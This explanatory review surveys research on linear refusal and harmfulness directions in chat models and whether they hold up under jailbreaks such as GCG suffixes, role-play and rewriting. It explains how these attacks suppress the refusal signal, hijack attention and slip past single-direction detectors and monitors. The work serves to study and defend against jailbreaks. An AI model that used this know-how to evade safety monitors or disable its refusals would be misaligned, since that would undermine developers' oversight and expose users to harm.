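# Do linear safety representations hold up on adversarially optimized inputs?

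## What linear safety directions are and how they can fail

Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to refuse requests that could lead to harm. Harmful and harmless requests produce measurably different internal states in these models, and a single fixed direction in the space of those states often separates the two. Researchers call this separation linear because a request's score along the direction is a weighted sum. Computing the score takes very little computation, so a developer could check every incoming request and block those that score too high. This filter could fail on jailbreaks, which are inputs altered to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers usually find the direction using plain requests, so a disguised harmful request may not score high enough to be blocked.

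### Activations, layers and chat templates

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then processes the result and adds its own output. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. An activation with n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed vector in the same space. To measure how far an activation x lies along a direction r, one divides r by its length, which gives the unit vector r̂, and takes the dot product:

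projection = r̂ · x = r̂₁x₁ + r̂₂x₂ + … + r̂ₙxₙ

Attention runs only backwards, so an activation reflects only its own token and the tokens before it. It therefore matters a good deal which token's activation is examined. A user's instruction reaches a chat model inside a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The template tokens after the instruction have no content of their own, but the model computes their activations with the whole request available. It predicts the first word of its reply from the last of these tokens, so that token's activation should contain some trace of a coming refusal.

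### Extracting the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for that trace in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They took 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran each through the model and recorded the activation at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. For each combination of layer and token position they then computed a difference in means:

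r = (1/128) Σ x(harmful prompt) − (1/128) Σ x(harmless prompt)

The difference-in-means vector points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Computing it requires no training, but it doesn't account for how widely the activations for individual prompts vary around each average.

This leaves one candidate for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by their effect on behaviour, using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They picked the candidate whose removal most reduced the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones and that removing it scarcely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only promote the particular words that open a refusal. They chose layer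 12 of 32 at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3 8B, and layer 15 of 24 at the last token in Qwen 1.8B. The procedure does not select for accuracy in separating harmful from harmless prompts, which matters if the refusal direction is to be used as a detector.

### Testing whether the direction causes refusal

Two groups of prompts can differ along a direction that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Harmful requests might mention weapons more often, for instance, and a direction that tracked weapons would then separate the groups without having anything to do with refusal. To rule this out, researchers change the activations while the model runs and look at what it writes. They can add the direction, replacing x with x + r, or remove it:

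x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Removing the direction from an activation sets its projection onto that direction to zero and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on the direction. If adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction is enough to produce refusal.

In the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, removing the refusal direction suppressed refusals, and adding it caused refusals of harmless requests. In Llama-3 8B, removal cut the share of answers to harmful requests that contained a stock refusal phrase from 0.95 to 0.01. It cut the share rated safe by Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, from 0.97 to 0.15. The two final shares differ because some answers neither refuse nor do harm. For example, when a prompt demanded irrefutable evidence for a flat Earth, Llama-3 70B explained that there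 was none. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than one per cent on average, except on TruthfulQA, whose questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes and so are close to what models refuse. Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence when a user asked for that exact sentence, so it is unlikely that the intervention merely blocked certain words.

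Later work has repeated the test with less clear-cut results. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusals of benign requests stayed at zero. By November 2026 the test had become a routine check. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses it to confirm that an extracted direction governs refusal before turning to other questions. As a control, the paper also tests the effect of removing the direction on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The probability that the model gave to the correct letter hardly changed, so the direction does not seem to encode the knowledge itself.

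*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 reduced its refusal rate from 0.25 to zero and barely changed its performance on moral judgements. In a reasoning model such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning written before the answer can change whether the model refuses, so an activation from before that reasoning starts may not determine the outcome.

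Two studies differ on where the refusal direction comes from. Arditi and colleagues found that in base models, which have not yet gone through chat training, activations already show high similarity to the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones. They concluded that safety training reuses an existing representation. Reblitz-Richardson extracted a separate direction from the OLMo-3 base model and compared it with the chat model's. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.155. That is about twice the value expected from a matched random comparison, but still low enough to suggest that the chat model's direction is largely new. Both findings can be true, since a direction with a small overlap can still separate two groups that lie far enough apart. They leave open whether the refusal direction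 is fundamentally a representation of harm learned in pretraining.

Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional name and allow that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger", or something hard to put into words. They could not tell which from their data, because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones.

### Harmfulness as a separate direction

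To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the template. They suspected a difference because they had noticed that a model may stop refusing the same prompt when the template marker after the instruction is missing.

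Zhao and colleagues found that prompts cluster by content at the last instruction token and by whether the model refuses them at the last template token. A harmful instruction that the model accepts lies nearer to refused harmful instructions than to accepted harmless ones at the last instruction token, but it lies among the accepted ones at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues call the difference in means at the last instruction token the harmfulness direction. In Llama2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1.

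Adding either direction to a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions do different work. For that, Zhao and colleagues devised a reply-inversion task. They placed the user's instruction inside a question about whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it could not. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, since a harmful instruction now calls for the agreeable word. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcome with a request for a cake recipe and a request for bomb-making instructions:

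| Instruction inside the question | Answer without steering | After shifting harmfulness | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful (bomb) | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmless row is weaker evidence than it might seem. The answer there was already "No", which is also a word of refusal, so a push towards refusal would have left it unchanged whatever else the push did. The harmful row is stronger evidence because a direction that represented harm should have kept the answer at "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction instead changed it to "No", which amounts to calling the dangerous request safe. However, answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it, so the experiment is better evidence that the refusal direction promotes words with a refusing sense than that it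 affects a decision to decline.

Other methods support the same conclusion. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separated a recognition axis from a refusal axis in three models and found them strongly opposed in early layers and nearly unrelated in deep ones. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in four models effectively use between about 9 and 15 dimensions at the template token where the model commits to a reply, compared with more than 33 at content tokens.

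A researcher who reads "the safety direction" at the template token may be measuring whether the model is about to refuse, which is what jailbreaks are designed to change. Arditi and colleagues found that an optimized suffix suppressed the refusal direction in one small model, but Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal largely in place.

### Several directions that act alike

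Later evidence also challenges the "single" direction in the 2024 paper's title. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others concern requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human being. One covers benign prompts that models wrongly refuse. The 11 directions are clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety categories are more similar to each other than to the rest.

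However, steering with any of the directions has almost the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts on which each unsteered model refused half of the requests it should refuse and half of those it should answer. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma-2-9B raised both refusal rates above 90%. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. With the direction from humanizing requests, it stressed that it was not a person, and with the one from incomplete requests, it briefly expressed confusion. Joad and colleagues attribute the similarity to a small set of features shared by all 11 categories, which they found using sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks an activation down into a few active features. They also found a longer tail of specialised features.

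Part of this agreement comes from how strongly the directions were applied. Once a model refuses nearly everything, the effects of any two directions will look alike. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker settings and report the same overall trade-off, with refusals rising somewhat more slowly for the categories unrelated to safety. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had little effect on Qwen-7B.

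On a test covering all categories together, removing the direction for a single category flipped between 14% and 39% of refusals in Llama-3 8B, and between 0% and 14% in Gemma-2-9B. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories flipped 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. Results for Qwen-7B varied more, with single-category directions flipping from under 1% to 73.5% and the mixture flipping 87.1%. Arditi and colleagues measured a near-total loss of refusal in Llama-3 8B, but their test contained only harmful requests, and the effect of removing one direction depends on which refusals are counted.

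Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, reached a related result within harmful requests alone. They used optimisation, rather than averaged activations, to search for directions that pass the adding and removing tests, and then for regions of such directions. Each region is a cone, formed by combining several vectors at right angles to each other with weights of zero or more, and every such combination mediates refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly in the higher dimensions.

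Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that orthogonal directions can still affect each other. Removing one direction from an activation doesn't change the projection onto an orthogonal direction at that point in the computation. But later layers are nonlinear, and there removing one direction weakened the other. When they searched for directions that stayed unaffected at every layer by the removal of the others, they still found several that mediate refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together disabled refusal more thoroughly than removing the difference-in-means direction. A monitor built on one direction can therefore miss a change in refusal that occurs through another.

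### Three senses of "holding up"

The simplest detector is a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum and compares the score with a threshold. The weights can come from the refusal direction, in which case the score is the projection onto that direction, or from fitting to labelled prompts. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of attack prompts that it flags. A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags every prompt also catches every attack.

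Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random attack prompt above a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs no threshold, so two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false-positive rate. A detector that scores 90% of attacks above every benign prompt and the other 10% below every benign prompt has an AUROC of 0.90 and can catch 90% of attacks with no false positives. A detector that scores 10% of benign prompts above every attack and the other 90% below every attack also has an AUROC of 0.90, but it catches no attacks at any false-positive rate below 10%.

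The claim that a direction "holds up" under attack can mean at least three things. One is that attacked prompts still project on the harmful side, closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. This concerns what information the activations contain. Researchers often support it with averages over many prompts, which can hide individual prompts that crossed to the harmless side.

Holding up can mean that a detector with a fixed threshold still flags the attacked prompts. Researchers must set the threshold using ordinary data, before anyone has seen the attack. If they adjust it afterwards, they learn that a suitable threshold existed, which is of little help to a developer who had to choose one in advance.

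Holding up can also mean that the direction still controls behaviour, so that adding it to the model's activations on an attacked prompt restores the refusal. A direction can detect harmfulness well without controlling behaviour. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary the amount of computation each token receives, reports that a probe at layer 16 detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.946. But changing one decision about a later layer could turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one, or the reverse, while the probe still marked the prompt as strongly harmful.

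A toy model with two numbers per activation shows how the three can differ. Suppose activations average (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (−1, 1) on harmless ones, and every ordinary prompt's activation lies within one unit of its group's average. The difference in means is (4, 0) and the unit vector is (1, 0), so the projection is the first coordinate. A threshold of 1, halfway between the averages, separates the two groups without error.

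An attacker rewrites a harmful request, and its activation moves to (0.5, 4). The projection is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the prompt passes as harmless. But the activation is far from both groups, about 3.4 units from the harmless average and 3.9 from the harmful one. Its second coordinate is 4, while every ordinary prompt has a value between 0 and 2. The two groups did not differ on that coordinate, so the linear test gives it zero weight and ignores the one number that would have revealed the attack. Real activations have far more dimensions where this can happen. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Wollschläger and colleagues studied, an activation has 5,120 numbers, so a single direction leaves 5,119 dimensions unmeasured.

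A second check, on a prompt's distance from the two averages, would catch the prompt at (0.5, 4). It would also flag harmless questions with an unusual second coordinate, perhaps because they are in a language missing from the original data, and this would raise the false-positive rate. An attacker who knew of the check could aim for (0.5, 1), which passes both tests.

The projection and the detector can also disagree. An attacked prompt at (1.5, 1) still projects on the harmful side, but the detector would miss it if a developer had raised the threshold to 2 to avoid flagging innocent questions about sensitive subjects. Developers can also use the direction to control the model, by removing it or adding to it. Removing it moves both averages to (0, 1), which eliminates the difference between the groups. Adding (4, 0) to the attacked prompt at (0.5, 4) moves it to (4.5, 4), far past either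 threshold. Whether the model then refuses has to be tested, because the later layers also process the second coordinate, and ordinary prompts never gave them a value of 4 there.

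## Optimized suffixes

An optimized suffix is a string that makes a model comply when an attacker appends it to a harmful request. An automated search finds the string by changing it piece by piece and keeping the changes that help. In Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the most studied search method, a change helps if it makes the model more likely to open its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". A model that begins this way often goes on to give the harmful content. The finished suffix usually makes no sense to people, but it often works on requests that were not used in the search.

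Standard GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its response by agreeing to the request. It doesn't optimize against the refusal direction or any detector, so any effect on the model's safety directions is a by-product. Two early studies reached opposite conclusions about how large this effect is.

### An early disagreement

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 benign ones and computed the difference between the activations of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, within each pair. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most. This vector distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed above 90% under two attacks, a single optimized suffix and a hand-written request to begin the reply agreeably,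 even though the model refused only 16% of harmful instructions with the suffix and 65% with the request. They concluded that Vicuna has a consistent internal concept of harmfulness and that something else must explain why it complied.

A steering experiment in the same paper supports them. Adding the vector to the activations raised refusals of harmful instructions under the suffix from 16% to 81%, while the model still followed 92% of harmless instructions, down from 98%. The harmless instructions apparently carried the suffix too, since how often the model followed them changed with the attack. Adding the same vector for every prompt cannot by itself make the model refuse harmful prompts and follow harmless ones, so some difference between them must have remained in the activations.

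The accuracy figure covers harmful and harmless instructions together, including harmful ones that the model refused. It therefore doesn't show that harm was represented accurately in 90% of successful jailbreaks, which is how *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) summarizes it. The figure does give a rough lower bound. If half the test prompts were harmful and every error fell on them, the vector would have misclassified at most 20 in 100 harmful prompts. The model failed to refuse 84 in 100 under the suffix, so the vector would still have classified at least 64 of those 84, or about three quarters, as harmful.

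Arditi and colleagues found the opposite for the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, and noted the conflict. They used 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused and one adversarial suffix that worked on many requests. They ran each instruction on its own, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless instructions for comparison. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token.

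The similarity was very high for the plain harmful instructions and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell sharply, close to the level for harmless instructions. Since random suffixes didn't cause this drop, extra text between the request and the end of the prompt can't alone explain it.

Cosine similarity can also fall because an activation grows in other directions. In the two-number toy model, moving an activation from (3, 1) to (3, 4) leaves its projection at 3 but lowers its cosine similarity with the first axis from 0.95 to 0.60. This is unlikely to explain the result in Qwen, because the parts of the model that normally write most strongly to the refusal direction also wrote much less to it. A more serious limitation, which Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiment covered only one suffix and one small model.

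### Thousands of suffixes on four models

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on a much larger scale, with 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models (100 for each of 100 harmful requests). In every model, the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction, while the three least successful reduced it only slightly. All of these suffixes came from the same kind of search, so the size of the drop is related to a suffix's success and not just to the presence of optimized gibberish.

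They then asked what predicts whether a suffix found for one request will work on another. Their statistical model used three measures: how far the request's activation lies along the refusal direction without a suffix, how far the suffix pushes the activation back along that direction, and how far the suffix moves it at right angles to that direction. The data included 990,000 combinations of suffix and request for each language model. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when its measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

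| Measure | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's position along the refusal direction | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Shift at right angles | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

In Qwen, a push one standard deviation stronger multiplies the odds of success by about 21. The push is the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's starting position matters more. The shift at right angles predicts success in all four models on its own, but once the push is included, the shift's effect is small and changes sign between models. For GCG suffixes, most of the movement that matters seems to occur along the direction a linear detector would measure, unlike in the toy example, where an attack evaded detection by changing the second coordinate.

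The correlation does not show that the push away from refusal causes attacks to succeed, since the push and the compliant reply may have a common cause. Ball and colleagues tried to test causation by rewording each request in ten ways. As they had predicted, versions further along the refusal direction were harder to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. Rewarding the push during the search also raised the success rate on Llama 3.2, but only from 1.4% to 2.1% at best.

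### Did the two studies measure different things?

Ball and colleagues found that successful suffixes suppress the refusal direction in a version of Vicuna, the model in which *Representation Engineering* found the representation of harmfulness intact. The choice of model is therefore unlikely to fully explain the disagreement.

The choice of statistic could explain part of the conflict. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each prompt falls, so projections can drop a long way without affecting it. In the toy model, harmful prompts have projections between 2 and 4, and the threshold is 1. A suffix that lowered all of them by 1 would remove a quarter of the gap between the two groups and cause no errors. If the harmless prompts also have the suffix and drop by the same amount, the gap doesn't change. But accuracy would still fall if harmful prompts with a suffix looked like harmless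 prompts with the same suffix.

The other possible explanation is that the two early studies used different kinds of vector, one representing harmfulness and the other refusal, in which case both were right. Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template. They found that jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. This is the most plausible way to reconcile the studies, but it assumes that the Vicuna vector represents harmfulness. Without an attack, Vicuna refused 99% of harmful instructions and followed 94% of harmless ones, so the prompts used to build the vector could hardly separate harm from refusal. The main reason to call it a harmfulness vector is that it persisted under attack, which makes the explanation circular.

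Suffixes also complicate the choice of which token to read. The last token before the template normally ends a request, but in an attacked prompt it ends a string of gibberish. A direction extracted from ordinary sentence endings may not mean the same thing there. Zhao and colleagues tested suffixes together with persuasion and prompt templates, and their conclusion applies only to certain jailbreak methods, so it does not establish that suffixes in general leave the representation of harmfulness intact. Measuring both vectors at both positions under the same suffixes, with thresholds set beforehand on ordinary prompts, would settle the question.

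### How a suffix displaces the request

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so adding a suffix does not change the model's activations at the tokens of the original request. Any information about harm at those tokens is still there, and the attack can succeed only by changing what information later tokens receive from them.

Arditi and colleagues found evidence of such a change. Each attention step has several heads, and each head takes a weighted combination of information from earlier tokens. The model adds the head's output to the activation, so projecting that output onto the refusal direction gives the head's direct contribution along that direction. Arditi and colleagues selected the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that contributed most on harmful instructions. These heads normally place most of their weight on the instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, the weight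 shifted to the suffix and the heads' contributions to the refusal direction fell sharply. Random suffixes had no comparable effect.

The shift in attention and the loss of the refusal signal occurred together, but the experiment did not test whether one caused the other. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested the role of attention directly, mostly on Gemma2-2B. The paper combined 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimized for a single request, with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. The suffixes came from 300 searches, some of them taken from intermediate stages, so many are related. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The paper calls this share a suffix's universality.

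They first took 1,000 successful attacks and prevented one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they did this to the template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they did it to the words of the reply. Even when they forced the reply to open with an agreeable phrase, blocking the template tokens' attention to the suffix defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The suffix therefore does more than produce the opening that the search aims for.

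The reverse test paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instruction. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one turned most of the failures into successes. Together, the two tests show that the suffix acts largely through the few template tokens before the reply, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction.

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from a given group of tokens. If y is the total output at one layer and y_T is the part that comes from group T, the share is:

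share of T = (y_T · y) / (y · y)

The shares of all groups add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the instruction contributes (1, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix's share is then 12/16, or 0.75, and the instruction's is 0.25. Ben-Tov and colleagues say a suffix hijacks the context when its share is markedly higher than that of other parts of the prompt.

On 30 harmful instructions, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including random text, formatting requests and hand-written jailbreaks. Successful GCG attacks also greatly reduced the instruction's share. In one example, the instruction's influence began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15.

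Suffixes that worked on many requests tended to hijack more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and hijacking strength at layer 20 was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks. The same trend appeared among attacks that the model refused, so hijacking strength isn't simply a consequence of success.

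Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5, the correlation was 0.62 at the best layer, based on 100 suffixes. On these two models and Gemma2, they also tried to weaken the hijacking by reducing the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. This method doesn't require knowing where the suffix is. On test sets where 60% of the attacks initially succeeded, it lowered the success rate to 9% in Gemma2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama-3.1. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points. The mechanism therefore matters beyond Gemma2, although it accounts for less of the attacks' success in Llama-3.1.

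Hijacking strength measures how much a suffix contributes, but not whether that contribution opposes refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how it relates to earlier work on directions. The findings fit together well, since a template token that receives little from the instruction has less to build a refusal signal from. But the evidence linking attention to the refusal direction itself still comes mainly from the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B.

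### The claim of a single mechanism

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) made the broader claim that adversarial attacks in general work by suppressing the refusal direction, which they call the refusal feature. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B against GCG and three other attacks. One uses another language model to rewrite the request, one alters the prompt through evolutionary search, and one uses jailbreak templates written by people.

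For each attack, the study took the prompts that succeeded and calculated the average change in activation from the original request to its attacked version. In all three models, this change was much more similar to the reverse of the refusal direction than chance would predict, except in the earliest layers. However, chance similarity is close to zero in a space with thousands of dimensions, so even a small similarity can be well above chance. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.5, three quarters of the change's squared length would lie in other directions. An average over successful attacks also cannot show whether failed attacks moved activations in the same way, or whether some prompts succeeded without moving activations like the average.

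Their second test intervened on the direction. On each attacked prompt they replaced the activation's projection onto the refusal direction with m, the average projection of the original harmful requests:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + m r̂

Restoring the direction brought back refusals even on optimized prompts, sharply reducing the success of all four attacks without any visible loss in the quality of the model's text. The direction therefore held up well in the third sense. The result also rules out the possibility that these attacks mostly leave the model unable to act on a refusal signal.

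This result is weaker evidence about how the attacks worked. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, and it moves the average harmless prompt to the same projection m. A model might therefore refuse almost any prompt at that value, whether or not an attack had lowered the prompt's projection. The evidence that attacks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction is strongest for suffixes, which can be compared with random strings and failed GCG suffixes.

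Yu and colleagues also describe their feature as a linear predictor of harmfulness and measure it at the last token of the user's turn. If harmfulness and refusal are separate, as Zhao and colleagues argue, two attacks could both appear to suppress "the refusal feature" even though one mainly lowers harmfulness and the other refusal.

Some suffixes succeed even when the refusal feature is no longer essential. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse with the feature removed, and GCG still succeeded on 13% of requests, compared with 27% before. In several of these cases, the suffix led the model to answer in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the feature was too narrow because they had computed it from a limited range of harmless instructions. If so, there could still be one mechanism, but a single direction computed from ordinary English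 prompts would not fully capture it.

Kumar and Ahuja argue against looking for one explanation of all jailbreaks. Their method starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It replaces the value of one sparse-autoencoder feature at one token of the jailbreak with the value from the original request, choosing the replacement that should bring the model's first word closest to the refusal. It repeats this until the model refuses. In a Llama chat model this took six changes on average, whereas two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. The most important changes were at the tokens of the user's request in earlier layers and almost entirely at punctuation and template tokens in later layers.

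Yu and colleagues could still be right even though several changes are needed, because different changes in early layers could all weaken the same refusal signal later on. But the need for several changes means that "suppresses the refusal direction" describes a late stage of an attack and may leave out what distinguishes one attack from another. A suffix can weaken the signal by drawing attention away from the request, while a rewritten request may weaken it by changing the words that the model reads as harmful.

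## Role-play, rewriting and code-framed requests

Many jailbreaks use readable text instead of optimized gibberish. A role-play attack surrounds the request with a persona and a story. A rewriting attack rewords the request itself, often using a second language model to generate new versions until the target model complies. A code-framed attack presents the request as a programming task.

Unlike a suffix, these attacks can change the activations at the request's own tokens. A persona placed before the request affects the activations at every later token, and a rewritten request has different tokens. Information about harm could therefore be lost at the request's tokens, before it reaches the template tokens.

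### Lower scores on most models

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful questions in four chat models (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). To find a harmfulness vector, they had ChatGPT turn each question into a harmless one with most of the same words, then took the difference in means between the two sets. The shared wording makes it less likely that the vector tracks topic or sentence structure.

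They then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations that successful jailbreaks produced at the end of the instruction. In most of the models, the similarity was well below the average for harmful questions without a jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

The size of the drop in similarity was a poor guide to how well different types of jailbreak worked. The two types that lowered similarity most placed the question among harmless tasks or among requests for poems. In Vicuna 13B, the first worked on 79% of questions and the second on only 33%. In Qwen, an evil persona worked on 97% of questions with a fairly small drop. The push away from refusal predicted success well among GCG suffixes, but those were all attacks of one kind.

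It is also unclear what the drop measures. Ball and colleagues took their vector at the chat-template tag that closes the user's instruction. Zhao and colleagues later found that activations at that tag group by whether the model refuses. Since the measured jailbreaks had all succeeded, a low value there may only reflect that the model was about to comply. Because of this problem, Ball and colleagues computed a second vector from averages over all tokens of the question. With it, the drops were weaker in every model except MPT 7B, though the overall pattern was similar. Part of the original drop was therefore probably a loss of refusal.

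Ball and colleagues also tested whether different jailbreaks share an effect. For each type, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activation that the jailbreak causes. Most of these vectors had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. When they subtracted any one of them while a model processed previously successful jailbreaks of various types, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. The attacks therefore have something in common, even though their text looks very different. But the objection to Yu and colleagues' restoration experiment applies here too, since subtracting a vector that points partly away from refusal would push any prompt towards refusal.

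### Harmfulness without refusal

Zhao and colleagues avoided confusing harm with refusal by scoring each jailbreak twice, at the last instruction token for harmfulness and at the last template token for refusal. Each score reflects whether the activation is closer to those of refused harmful instructions or those of accepted harmless ones. Jailbreaks had negative refusal scores overall, but some kept a high harmfulness score. Their conference slides describe jailbroken prompts in general as internally harmful, but the measurements better support the paper's abstract, which limits the finding to "certain jailbreak methods".

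Latent Guard is a detector built on the harmfulness clusters. It was compared with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The comparison used prompts that had jailbroken the model under study. On persuasion prompts, which argue for the request or give it a respectable purpose, Latent Guard reached 75% accuracy with Qwen2, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On the other attacks, the two were roughly comparable, and Latent Guard was sometimes better.

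These persuasion prompts are all harmful, so a detector could raise its accuracy on them by flagging more of everything. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Latent Guard was also particularly good at recognizing harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. Still, it classified a quarter of the persuasion prompts as harmless. The attacks were also static, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against someone trying to evade it. The detector did hold up against a different kind of tampering, since the harmfulness signal hardly changed after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions.

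More detailed evidence for role-play comes from Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play wrappers and paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. In three model families, they measured the difference between the average harmful and average benign activation, first for plain requests (r) and then for the same requests inside a wrapper (d). They calculated how much of the original difference remained:

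retention = (d · r) / (r · r)

A value of 1 means the difference along the original direction is as large as before, and 0 means none of it is left. If r is (4, 0), retention is 12/16, or 0.75, when d is (3, 2) and 4/16, or 0.25, when d is (1, 2). Chowdhury and colleagues computed retention separately over the tokens of the request and over the template tokens that open the assistant's turn.

When the wrapper removed a refusal, retention stayed high at the request but fell at the start of the assistant's turn. Wherever some requests lost their refusal and others kept it, retention there fell further for those that lost it. This links the drop to whether the model refuses, which measuring only successful jailbreaks could not do. Role-play prompts from an automated generator produced a similar pattern.

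Chowdhury and colleagues also split each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that did little by itself could have a large effect alongside the others, so the persona's contribution to the attack depends on the other parts. Reversing selected activation changes at the opening tokens of the assistant's turn restored refusals, which is evidence that those changes contributed to the compliance.

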